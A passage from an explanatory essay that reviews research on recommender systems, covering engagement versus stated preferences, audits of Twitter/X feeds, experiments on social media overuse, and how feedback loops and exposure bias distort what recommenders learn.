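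Surveys have the same problem, because answering a question is also behaviour. When Ruth says she wants fewer celebrity quarrels, we have to assume that she is honest and knows her own mind. That is usually much safer than assuming she wants whatever she clicks. Designers who rank by clicks as a measure of preference are making that second assumption, whether or not they wrote it down.

Anwar and colleagues assume that people give more weight to lasting value when they rate something than when they choose it. This lets them estimate value and temptation separately by comparing ratings with choices. They tested the method on MovieLens, a large collection of real film ratings, where it outperformed ranking by ratings or clicks alone. But MovieLens doesn't record which recommended films people passed over, so the researchers simulated those choices. They also assumed that temptation had no effect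 on the ratings, and scored each method using the values their own model had estimated. The test shows that the method works if the assumptions hold, but it doesn't check the assumptions themselves.

### What the timing of return visits might reveal

Kleinberg and his co-authors suggest that platforms look at how many people visit as well as how long they stay, since long sessions combined with fewer visits would point to moreish content. In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), Agarwal, Usunier and other researchers at Meta propose a related method, which estimates utility from when users come back. They assume that a worthwhile session makes a user more likely to return for a long time afterwards, while the effect of a merely moreish one soon fades.

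They represent visits with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. The rate at which Ruth visits at time t is:

rate(t) = μ + the sum over past visits of [α₁β₁e^(−β₁d) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂d)]

Here μ is her background rate of visiting, and d is the time since a given past visit. α₁ and α₂ are the expected numbers of further visits that the past visit triggers through impulse and through utility, respectively. β₁ and β₂ set how quickly each effect fades. The method depends on β₁ being larger than β₂, so that impulse fades faster.

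Most of the simulations use β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1. If, for example, α₁ and α₂ are both 0.25 and time is measured in days, impulse adds 1.00 to Ruth's rate of visits per day immediately after the session, and utility adds 0.25. A day later, impulse adds only 0.02 and utility adds 0.09. Her visits in the first hours therefore mostly reflect impulse, and later ones mostly reflect utility. If she keeps returning for days after sessions full of cycling videos, but only within the hour after sessions full of celebrity quarrels, the method infers that she values the cycling videos more.

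To apply this to single items, the researchers describe each item with a list of numbers, as in collaborative filtering. They then estimate two lists for Ruth, one for what tempts her and one for what she values, and rank items by the second. They prove that, with enough data, this method recovers both lists if three conditions hold. The two effects must fade at different speeds, her sessions must cover varied enough content, and what the platform shows her must not depend on when she visited before. The last condition is hard to meet because recommenders normally use a person's recent history to decide what to show next.

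All of the experiments used synthetic data generated by the model that the method assumes. The estimates improved with more data, but when both effects faded at the same speed, the method could not separate what the simulated user valued from what tempted her. When her impulses conflicted even slightly with her values, ranking by a mixture of the two gave her little more than half of the achievable utility, while ranking by estimated utility gave her all of it.

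The test of fading speeds used more than a million sessions from a single simulated user. Ruth would need about 280 years to produce that many if she opened the app ten times a day. The experiments don't show that the method needs that much data, and the researchers suggest pooling people who behave alike. But pooling would combine Ruth with Omar if their visits looked similar, and the method is meant to tell such people apart.

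Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet tested their model in the real world. Live experiments have addressed the simpler question of whether a system can increase return visits. *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (Liu, 2024) treats a return visit as an overall measure of satisfaction with the previous session and reports online tests of a system that optimises for return visits. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that a method based on users' revisits improved long-term retention in an experiment with 24 million people. Retention measures whether people came back, not whether they were glad they did, and neither system tries to separate impulse from utility as Agarwal and colleagues' model does.

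Even if the model passed a test on real users, its mathematics could at most separate an effect that fades quickly from one that fades slowly. Calling the slow one "utility" is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. That assumption can fail, as it did with Ruth, who kept returning for biscuits she no longer wanted. Agarwal and his co-authors leave long-term addictive behaviour out of their model. They cite evidence that utility and long-term retention are positively correlated, and expect return visits to be a better guide overall than engagement. That is a reasonable assumption about the average user, but it does little to protect someone whose returns have become habitual.

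### Which preference counts?

The arguments so far mostly depend on treating Ruth's considered judgement as the measure of what is good for her, which is open to question. She enjoys the Doritos while eating them, and her disapproval may simply come from anxiety or snobbery. A company that decides she doesn't really want what she keeps choosing looks paternalistic.

Kleinberg and colleagues say that they take the side of system 2 and count its preferences as the person's "actual" ones. Their results depend on this choice. At p = 0.9 in the table, Ruth views nine items after system 2 has lost interest, and her utility in the model excludes any enjoyment they bring. If we value that enjoyment at g per item, her utility becomes 1 + 9g. If g is greater than 1, the value of her time elsewhere, the long session is better for her than the five-item session, which is worth 10. Whether the platform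 has harmed her then depends on whether the pleasure of idle scrolling is worth more than what she gives up for it, and session logs don't record that.

Deliberation can also be a poor guide. *The Inversion Problem* accepts that in predictable settings where people have had plenty of practice, automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones, sometimes by a wide margin. Considered judgements are also unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people reported different values depending on the order of the questions, and in which some people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. If we distrust clicks because circumstances sway them, we should distrust reflection somewhat for the same reason.

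There is also evidence that recommendations based on past behaviour can benefit people. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues found that personalised rankings substantially increased consumer surplus compared with showing everyone the same bestsellers, though some people gained much more than others. Consumer surplus is the difference between what something is worth to buyers and what they pay for it. But economists usually estimate that worth from people's choices, so the result can't show whether those choices reflect what people want.

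A system that follows behaviour can still override people's choices, contrary to the assumption behind the charge of paternalism. Ruth had already decided to keep only small bags in the house, and the pantry replaced that decision with one based on how she behaves when a bag is open. A feed raises much the same problem because it has to put something first. Ranking by clicks favours the choices Ruth makes in the moment over the ones she makes in advance, which is no more neutral than doing the reverse.

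If Ruth keeps listening to what a music service plays, it may only mean that correcting the service is too much trouble. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives the example of a person who wants calm music while working and uses a service that automatically plays one track after another for as long as they keep listening. Suppose that lively music holds Ruth for ten tracks and calm music for four. A service that maximises listening would gain by switching to calm music only if she accepted the lively music less than 40% of the time, so she would have to repeatedly turn down music that would absorb her.

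Defenders of reflective preference can add that they are applying the user's own standard, not someone else's. *The Inversion Problem* imagines that 50-year-old pantry owners deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes are less troubled. A good pantry would treat the two groups differently. But this defence depends on how well the pantry knows the individual. If it cuts Ruth's supply because other people her age have regrets, it is applying their standard to her, and the complaint of paternalism is fair.

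The objection undermines the idea that a person's deliberate preferences are her true ones. Kleinberg, Ludwig and their co-authors concede in a note that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, "whatever that may even mean". But the objection does much less to justify ranking by clicks, which has the same problem and implicitly favours what the user chooses in the moment. The dispute is easiest to resolve when the user has already acted on her considered view, by buying small bags, setting a time limit or turning off autoplay, because a platform can respect that decision without a theory of which self is the real one.

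It is hardest to resolve when the user has expressed no such wish. *The Inversion Problem* argues, for example, that people explore too little, so their past choices understate how much they like variety. A recommender that acted on this would have to show Ruth things she has neither chosen nor asked for, based on a psychological generalisation that may not be true of her.

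## Do users want what their engagement selects?

A log can't show whether Ruth wants what she clicks, but researchers can ask her and compare her answers with what a feed picks for her. Researchers have done this for posts in two audits of X, the first when it was still Twitter. A large experiment tested the related question of whether people spend more time on social media than they would choose in advance.

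### Twenty tweets per person

Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). Each installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their personalised timeline, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement. The extension covered the page meanwhile so that nobody read the tweets early. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed.

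Participants then read the roughly twenty tweets in random order, with the two timelines mixed together. For each tweet, they reported which emotions its author expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If a tweet was political, they also judged how partisan it was and whether it was hostile to the other side.

The chronological tweets show what Ruth would get from her own choice of accounts. If she follows angry people, both timelines will contain angry tweets, so any extra anger in the personalised one must come from something Twitter added. If engagement were a good guide to what she says she wants, the personalised timeline should also contain more tweets she wants to see.

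The table gives the difference between the personalised timeline and the chronological one, in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Political tweets in the personalised timeline were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. They left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). Readers felt more of every emotion measured, including happiness. The researchers had expected the personalised timeline to make people happier and less angry, because platforms test their algorithms for whether users return.

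The last row of the table bears most directly on what users want. A chronological feed makes no predictions about Ruth, yet an algorithm built on predicted responses was only slightly better at showing people tweets they wanted, and was worse with political ones. People's behaviour favoured the algorithm more clearly. Twitter's own experiments found that the personalised timeline increased the time people spent there. An independent experiment randomly assigned nearly 5,000 Americans to one feed or the other for seven weeks in 2023. It also found that engagement rose when people switched to the algorithmic feed, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026).

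Ranking may not explain the whole difference between the two timelines. A personalised timeline can include accounts the user doesn't follow, and people may have disliked some political tweets because they came from strangers. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. Answering the same questions about twenty tweets is tiring, too. To check the judgements about content, the researchers had GPT-4, a language model, label the tweets and got broadly the same results.

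The audit took place before Twitter became X in July 2023 and changed its ranking model and weights, so these effect sizes may not describe the feed Ruth sees now.

### Ranking by the answers

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a third timeline. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more. They then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This timeline was bound to contain more tweets that people said they wanted, so its other differences are more interesting.

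Compared with the engagement timeline, it contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both timelines. If Ruth were a Democrat, this ranking would show her fewer tweets by Republicans and fewer attacks on Democrats, but about as many attacks on Republicans. The researchers found no significant difference between the two timelines in how readers felt about either party.

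A small change avoided much of this problem. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostile content fell sharply and readers did not see more from their own side. A three-point scale produces many ties, so a tie-breaking rule can change the ranking considerably.

The researchers could only rearrange about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents if the pool had contained more of them. A platform choosing from thousands of posts could get quite different results.

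Facebook audits by Agan and colleagues suggested that people favour their own group more when they choose quickly. But on Twitter, ranking posts by users' considered answers showed people more posts from their own political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that political favouritism may be partly deliberate, unlike favouritism by race or religion. If so, asking people to reflect will not necessarily bring more posts from the other side into their feeds.

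### Personal values and promoted values

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked more broadly whether X promotes posts that express its users' values. They published the study in August 2026 but collected the data in September and October 2024, from 715 American users matched to the population on ethnicity, gender and party.

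The participants completed a survey based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which lists 19 values such as caring, tradition and the preservation of nature. A browser extension collected posts from their "Following" feed and their "For You" feed, whose posts X's algorithm selects. A language model trained on human judgements estimated how strongly each post expressed each value. The researchers then estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the "For You" feed, using only posts from accounts that the participants followed. This restriction avoids the problem of strangers' posts in the Twitter audit.

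X was more likely to promote posts that expressed tradition, conformity to rules and the security of society, and less likely to promote those that expressed caring, dependability or concern for nature.

The researchers ranked the 19 values by how much each person held them and by how much the algorithm promoted them, then measured the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The researchers made the same comparison for the posts people followed, liked, reposted and replied to.

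| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Values the algorithm promotes | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values users think it promotes | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Posts the user likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replies to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

The average correlation for promoted values was −0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to −0.13. In a second, preregistered study, the figure was −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans. The difference between the parties therefore looks reliable, but the results do not show that X's algorithm works against everybody's values.

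The result is also milder than it may sound. The algorithm selected from posts that already leaned towards each user's values, so a weak push the other way could still leave Ruth with a feed that mostly suits her. The researchers also appear to have compared each person's values with the same set of promotion figures, estimated across all users. If so, the negative correlation shows that the values X promotes overall differ from those people typically hold, but it can't show that X learned Ruth's own values and selected against them.

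What people value in life also doesn't translate neatly into what they want to read. Ruth may care most about kindness and open X to read about bicycle gears. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) comes closer to measuring what people want from a feed, because its participants configured feeds by the values they wanted to see. The order of posts in these feeds was uncorrelated with the order in X's engagement feed. This suggests that X's algorithm ranks posts independently of users' chosen values rather than against them.

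### Arguing with posts they dislike

The mismatch might come from replies. The rows for likes, reposts and replies show that people mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, probably because people also reply to object. Epstein and colleagues connect this to earlier research on a "confrontation effect", in which people engage more with content that contradicts their views.

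Suppose Ruth sees a post about cutting funds for cycle lanes from a politician she can't stand, and she writes an angry reply. X's model learns that she replies to posts like this. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement the researchers recorded, but under the 2023 weights a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. The next such post therefore ranks higher, Ruth argues with that one too, and the model predicts a higher probability that she will reply to the one after it.

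The paper found that people were more likely to reply to content they disagreed with, but less likely to like or repost it. Stanford University's press summary, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, says more broadly that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

The evidence about replies is thin as well. The researchers had value labels for 961 acts of engagement by 149 people, and 6.8% of 961 is only about 65 replies. They present the cycle as an explanation consistent with their results and call for a larger, causal test. Interviewed for 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein left open why Democrats fared worse. They may argue more with posts they dislike, or X may carry more right-wing posts for them to argue with.

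### Time people would rather not spend

Both audits depend on what people say, but in *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) observed people acting on a wish to use social media less. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, about 40% said they would ideally cut their phone use by more than a fifth, and about 42% wanted no change.

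The researchers randomly assigned two treatments. One paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks, and their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that part of their earlier use came from habit.

The other treatment let people set daily time limits, which took effect the next day and which most people could not override immediately. Nobody paid them to do this, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which they would have little reason to do if they were content with how they used their phones.

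Allcott and colleagues combined these results in a mathematical model to estimate how much less people would have used the apps with perfect self-control. They assumed that the limits removed self-control problems entirely, which gives a direct reduction of 22 minutes a day. But using the apps today also makes people want to use them more tomorrow. If Ruth cuts 22 minutes today, she will want to use them a little less tomorrow, so her use keeps falling until it levels off. In the model, the full reduction is 48 minutes a day, or 31% of all use.

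The 31% is therefore a model estimate that depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade and how demand responds to cost. Most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried gave a larger figure, as did adjusting the sample to resemble the American population. But their survey guided people through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, and they expect that offering the feature alone would have had less effect. The experiment also took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, when people were spending more time on screens.

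Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) return to the experiment in a policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, and show that the problem varies widely between people. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day to use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The brief estimates that this overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year in total, whereas estimates of the benefit people get from a single platform run from $50 billion to over $300 billion. So Ruth can spend too long on an app and still be much better off for having it.

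Later work suggests the same. The Danish competition authority tested prompts and other interruptions on young people's phones, including one that appeared every fifth time they opened social media. *Disrupting social media habits* (2025), the authority's report, found that the interventions halved participants' tendency to use social media during school hours, with stronger effects on those who had less self-control. The trial was fairly small, with 269 answers to the first survey and 208 to the last, according to its technical appendix.

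These experiments measured how long people used their phones but didn't change what the apps showed them. We therefore can't use them to determine how much of the unwanted time came from ranking by engagement and how much would have remained with any other feed.

### How far to trust the answers

Economists have usually trusted choices more than answers, partly because people may tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. Ruth may say she wants fewer angry tweets because it sounds better than admitting she enjoys them. The Twitter audit gives some reason to doubt that this fully explains the gap between users' answers and their engagement. People trying to look good would presumably have rejected attacks on either side, but ranking tweets by users' answers barely reduced attacks on their opponents.

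People's sincere answers can also describe something other than their own wants. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults' ideas about a good news feed reflected concerns about what other people should see. Ruth may think feeds should carry more reporting on pensions but have no intention of reading it herself. The participants also judged feeds as a whole, weighing balance and variety, which questions about one post at a time don't capture. Ruth may say yes to each of twenty videos about gear changes without wanting a feed that shows her all twenty in a row.

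Survey answers are also scarce. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that many companies train models to predict how users would answer a survey and then use the predictions in ranking. According to the workshop, this can improve retention, but Ruth's "stated preference" about most posts would be a prediction of an answer she never gave. The platform would be extrapolating from a small number of answers, many of them from other people, which has some of the same problems as extrapolating from clicks.

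People may also be poor judges of what they will enjoy. Allcott and colleagues found that the control group underestimated its future use by only about 4%. But the people they paid to give up nearly an hour a day reported better concentration without any significant change in happiness, anxiety or satisfaction with life. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports that people enjoyed recommendations based on what they actually wanted more than those based on what they ideally wanted, but felt the latter were a better use of their time. What people say they want may therefore be a better guide to what they will approve of afterwards than to what they will enjoy.

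People can misjudge their feeds, too. In the X study, users of both parties thought the algorithm promoted values slightly similar to their own, but on average it did the opposite. A platform that asked these users whether their feeds reflected their values would have received a reassuring but wrong answer.

The Twitter audit avoids part of this problem because people judged tweets they had just read rather than imagined ones. The time-limit experiment avoids more of it because people gave up money and access to their apps. Such evidence deserves more weight than general opinions about what a feed should be like.

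### What could cause the gap

There is good evidence that the political posts people engage with differ from the ones they say they want, and that many people use social media more than they would choose in advance. The evidence about why is much weaker. The two-system model described earlier attributes this to impulse, and the time limits fit that explanation well, because people set them to restrict their own later use.

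Replies may be a poor guide for a different reason. Ruth may have posted her angry reply about cycle lanes deliberately, because she wanted to argue with that post, and X wrongly treated it as a sign that she wanted more posts like it. In that case, her self-control is fine and the mistake is the weight X gives to replies. Her likes and reposts would have been a better guide to what she values.

Some of the mismatch could also come from other people's reactions. Epstein and colleagues found that the most liked and reposted posts across X fitted participants' values less well than the posts participants had liked or reposted themselves. A model that predicts Ruth's responses partly from other users' responses may therefore show her what other users react to.

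People could also spend unwanted time on social media for social reasons. Allcott and colleagues cite research by Bursztyn and others on people who would prefer a platform not to exist but stay because everyone they know uses it. Such a person would say in a survey that she wants to use the platform less and then keep using it, without any failure of self-control.

Addiction in the clinical sense has less support. Gunschera et al. (2026) ran a version of the devaluation test and found no sign of habit in people who reported being addicted to social media. The test has a poor record with people, so the result does not rule out habits formed over years of use.

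Engagement can still be useful despite this gap. Jonathan Stray, who studies recommender systems, told Tech Policy Press in *Ranking content on signals other than user engagement* that ranking by engagement helps retain users over the long term and is not universally bad for them. The Twitter audit found a small positive result for tweets overall, which is consistent with his view.

A platform could test the explanation about replies by changing their weight for a random group of users and asking everyone which posts they wanted to see. X seems to have made a similar change to the weight of replies. After the study appeared, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that the model's reply predictions had been the largest source of "ragebait" (posts designed to provoke anger). He said that X had recently given replies to friends' posts fifteen times more weight, and that this cut ragebait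 by an order of magnitude. His account supports the explanation, but 404 Media's report of it includes no data and nothing about whether users preferred the new feed.

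## How does a recommender distort the record it learns from?

Ruth can only respond to what a recommender shows her. Her log reflects the system's past selections as well as her taste, and a model that learns from the log can fail to separate the two. This problem, known as exposure bias, would remain even if Ruth chose every click carefully and never regretted one.

### How folk disappears from the log

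Suppose Ruth uses a music service that shows her ten songs per page. She clicks 60% of the jazz songs she sees and 40% of the folk songs, and the service has estimated both rates correctly. A page of ten jazz songs gets 10 × 0.6 = 6 clicks on average. A page of six jazz songs and four folk songs gets 6 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.4 = 5.2. If the service ranks songs by predicted clicks, it will therefore show her only jazz, although she clicks folk songs two-thirds as often.

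The service then retrains its model on the new log. Say it showed Ruth 60 jazz songs and 40 folk songs in January, before it began ranking by clicks, and 100 jazz songs in each month after that. On average, her log would look like this:

| Log up to the end of | Jazz clicks | Folk clicks | Folk's share of clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 36 | 16 | 31% |
| February | 96 | 16 | 14% |
| March | 156 | 16 | 9% |

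If the service keeps only the last two months of data, folk's share at the end of March is zero, even though Ruth's taste has not changed.

The model's later estimates for folk depend on how it treats missing clicks. In the method by Hu and colleagues described earlier, a song that Ruth never clicked counts as weak evidence of no preference, whether she ignored it or never saw it. Each new folk song that the service doesn't show her therefore counts slightly against folk. A model that kept track of what it had shown her would leave its estimate at 40%. But it would still show her only jazz, since 40% is less than 60%, so it would collect no new evidence about folk.

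That matters most when the estimate is wrong. Suppose Ruth would click 70% of folk songs, and the service shows her ten as a test. There is about a 15% chance that she clicks five or fewer, which would make folk look worse than jazz. If the service then drops folk, it gets no more data that could correct the estimate. Overestimates tend to be corrected, because the service shows her more folk songs and her later responses bring the estimate back down. The errors that remain are therefore mostly underestimates of things she no longer sees. A service can find them only through exploration, which means showing her some items whose appeal is uncertain.

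*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) simulates this feedback loop and compares the genres in users' profiles with those in their initial profiles. According to the paper, one effect of the loop is a shift in how the profiles represent people's tastes. The average popularity of the recommended items also rose with each round, which could make the profiles of different user groups more alike.

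### Tastes that the system never finds

Collaborative filtering uses other people's clicks in place of those that Ruth never had the chance to make, but this can fail for people with unusual tastes. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) shows this mathematically. In the paper's version of the table of users and items, the recommender can observe a cell only by showing that item to that user. It then estimates the rest of the table using the simplest pattern that fits the observed cells, meaning the one that reproduces every row from the fewest basic taste profiles.

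Suppose a few listeners love only Faroese ballads, which nobody else likes. If the service happens never to have shown these listeners a ballad they love, it has no sign that anyone likes ballads. The researchers prove that, of the simplest ways to complete the table of who likes what, the one with the most zeros predicts that nobody likes any ballads. The service will then recommend other music to the ballad lovers, and the cells that could reveal the mistake will stay empty. In the researchers' examples, as few as 2 missing cells out of 100 can be enough to cause this mistake.

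The outcome isn't inevitable, because the table can be completed in other ways. The proof also assumes that the two groups' tastes don't overlap, although the researchers show that similar failures can occur with slight overlap.

### Two simulated years of shopping and listening

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt argued in 2018 that training recommenders on behaviour they have already influenced makes users more alike and serves them less well. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulates this feedback loop in more detail. It starts from two sets of real records, Amazon purchases by 1,021 Americans and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm, and tests eight recommenders on each.

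The simulation works as follows:

1. The recommender learns from the first months of real data.
2. On each simulated day, each user makes as many choices as the real person made on that day.
3. For each choice, there is a probability η that the user takes something from the recommender's list of 20 items, with higher-scoring items more likely. Otherwise, she chooses without the recommender. The researchers call η the adoption rate and set it to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100%.
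4. At the end of each month, the recommender retrains on a log that now includes the simulated choices. After the first year, it uses only the most recent twelve months and the original data.

The cycle runs for 24 months. When a user chooses without the recommender, she picks from a fixed mix of candidates, of which 40% are items currently popular with everyone, 40% are the items she has consumed most often, and 20% are random items that are new to her.

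Barlacchi and colleagues measure individual diversity with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is 0 if a user has consumed each of her items equally often and approaches 1 if nearly all her consumption goes to one of many items, so a lower figure means greater diversity. The measure ignores how many items there are. Someone who plays only two artists, ten times each, scores 0, the maximum diversity.

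The researchers found that higher adoption rates generally went with greater individual diversity at the end of the two years. The effect was strong on Last.fm but mild and less consistent on Amazon. Yet at any fixed adoption rate, individual diversity fell throughout the simulation. These invented Gini figures show how both can be true:

| Adoption rate | Gini at the start | Gini after two years |
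|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.50 |

People's consumption becomes less varied across both rows, although the last column alone would suggest that recommendations make it more varied. In the simulation, the adoption rate mainly affected where a group started, and all the groups then moved in the same direction.

The starting gap probably comes from how the simulated users choose. Without the recommender, 80% of a user's candidates are current bestsellers or her own favourites, so her choices concentrate on a few items. A list of 20 recommendations can spread them more evenly. But choices can become more even without users discovering new items. With SpectralCF, one of the recommenders, Last.fm users mostly redistributed their listening among artists they already played.

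### What makes diversity fall?

Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the decline in diversity over time to the feedback loop, but their results give some reason to doubt this. They report that diversity fell at all adoption rates, and one of the rates they tested was zero. If diversity also fell at that rate, recommendations can't have caused that decline, because nobody was following them.

The rules for choosing without the recommender could explain a decline at low adoption rates. A user's favourites always make up 40% of her candidates, so she keeps considering the items she has chosen most often. The formula for her choices also gives more weight to popular items if her past consumption is more uneven. A user who concentrates on a few items may therefore concentrate even more the following month, even without a recommender. Real people also hear about new things from friends, shops and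 the radio, and these may not always make up a fifth of what they consider.

But these rules can't explain a decline at an adoption rate of 100%, where users never choose for themselves. Either different causes produced similar declines at the two extremes, or something common to every run contributed to both.

One possible explanation is the measure of diversity, which appears to use each person's whole history up to that month. Such a figure can rise even if their behaviour stays the same. Suppose that every month Ruth buys coffee and one item she has never bought before. After six months, she has bought coffee six times and six other items once each, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.36. After thirty months, the coefficient is 0.47, which indicates less diversity, although half of her purchases each month are still new to her. Measuring each month separately would avoid the problem.

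The comparison between adoption rates is more informative because the runs with no adoption serve as a control. On Amazon, higher adoption generally reduced aggregate diversity, the variety in what all users together consume. With SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient for all purchases rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. When adoption rose from 20% to 80%, purchases of coffee rose by 36%, while purchases of other items in the paper's example fell by up to 86%. Retraining on those purchases will give a recommender more evidence that people want coffee, even though the simulated users follow the same rules in both runs.

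The loop doesn't have to produce this concentration. It rose most steeply with SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2, which recommended only 2 to 7% of the Amazon catalogue in tests before the simulation began. The other five recommenders covered 39 to 71%, and SGL, which had the highest precision, covered the most. On Last.fm, adoption had much less effect on aggregate diversity.

The simulation also can't show how far a log departs from what people like, because its users have no fixed tastes. When they choose for themselves, their choices depend on an item's general popularity and random noise, and their individual tastes enter only through the list of past favourites. Real people also don't follow every recommendation. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West point out that automated accounts that blindly follow recommendations end up with increasingly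 extreme content, whereas records of real users suggest that people mostly reach such content in other ways. Field data are therefore needed to find out whether real users' consumption becomes narrower.

### When taste changes along with the record

In the jazz example, the service distorted Ruth's record but did not change her taste. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) consider what happens if recommendations also change what people like. Their framework starts from the same score as collaborative filtering, s = u·v. The system converts this score into a predicted probability p that the user will like the item. A score of 0 gives 50%, and a positive score gives a higher probability.

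The framework assumes that people exaggerate their existing leanings in response to recommendations. If the system predicts that Ruth will probably like something, she is a little more likely to like it than predicted. If it predicts that she probably won't, she is a little less likely to. The exact rule is:

true probability = p + γ × a × 2.33 × s × e^(−s²)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is Ruth's sensitivity to what she sees. The factor a is 1 − p for positive scores and p for negative ones, which keeps the result between 0 and 1.

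If a service predicts 60% for jazz and 40% for folk, and γ is 0.5, Ruth's true probabilities are 76% and 24%. If the service updates its predictions to match, her tastes move again, to about 85% and 15%, and then to about 86% and 14%. The changes shrink because, under the formula, people with firm opinions are harder to influence, but they never stop. In the researchers' version, the service takes smaller steps in the same direction.

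Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items are varied enough, the scores can stay unchanged only if they are all zero and Ruth is equally likely to like or dislike every item. That state is unstable because any slight leaning starts to grow. When the items' features are uncorrelated, every nonzero score keeps moving further from zero.

In the simulations, recommendations became concentrated fastest when the system strongly favoured its top-scoring items and users were highly sensitive. The researchers also tested rare content, such as videos a platform considers problematic. For users who leaned towards it from the start, the chance of seeing it kept rising even when it made up only 0.1% of all items. Ordinary items with similar features led these users to it.

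These results depend heavily on the assumption that exposure strengthens people's leanings. Facebook's own summary of the work, *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), describes this as "a slight inclination to reinforce their opinion". But people also get bored. If Ruth is tired of jazz by the fiftieth song, she will like the next one less than the service predicts, and her response will bring the estimate back down. The proof doesn't show how often exposure has the assumed effect.

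A growing share of jazz in Ruth's log could therefore mean that the service stopped showing her folk, that listening to jazz made her like it more, or both. A log of her clicks on an all-jazz page can't rule out the first explanation, because it doesn't show whether she would still click on folk.

### Showing less of what people had clicked

Kalimeris and colleagues also report an experiment with Facebook's video recommender. A classifier flagged videos likely to contain borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. The researchers identified people for whom flagged videos made up more than 25% of what they saw, averaged over a week. For 37,000 of these people, the treatment group, the system multiplied each flagged video's score by 0.1, which ranked it much lower. Another 37,000 served as the control group.

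Over three weeks, the treatment group saw progressively fewer flagged videos than the control group, a statistically significant difference. Their overall interaction with content, including likes and comments, rose by "up to 2%" according to the paper, while Bhagat and colleagues give the increase as 2%. Neither account says whether this increase was statistically significant.

The result is striking because one might expect engagement to fall when a platform hides the videos its own model ranks highly. One possible explanation is that the model scored each video separately and did not account for the effect of seeing many similar ones. A user might click on one such video but close the app when every fourth video is like it. Another possibility is that the recommender was optimised for something else, such as watch time, and that people liked and commented more on whatever replaced the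 flagged videos.

Kalimeris and colleagues conclude that echo chambers (their term for the constant reinforcement of a user's preferences) can create a negative experience. The experiment doesn't really test this. It shows what happened when users who had seen a lot of one kind of content were shown less of it, but not how they came to see so much of it or whether their tastes had changed. More likes and comments also don't prove that people had a better time, for the reasons discussed in earlier sections. The result does show that a platform can reduce such users' exposure to that content without losing engagement, at least over three weeks.

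### Users who act to steer the system

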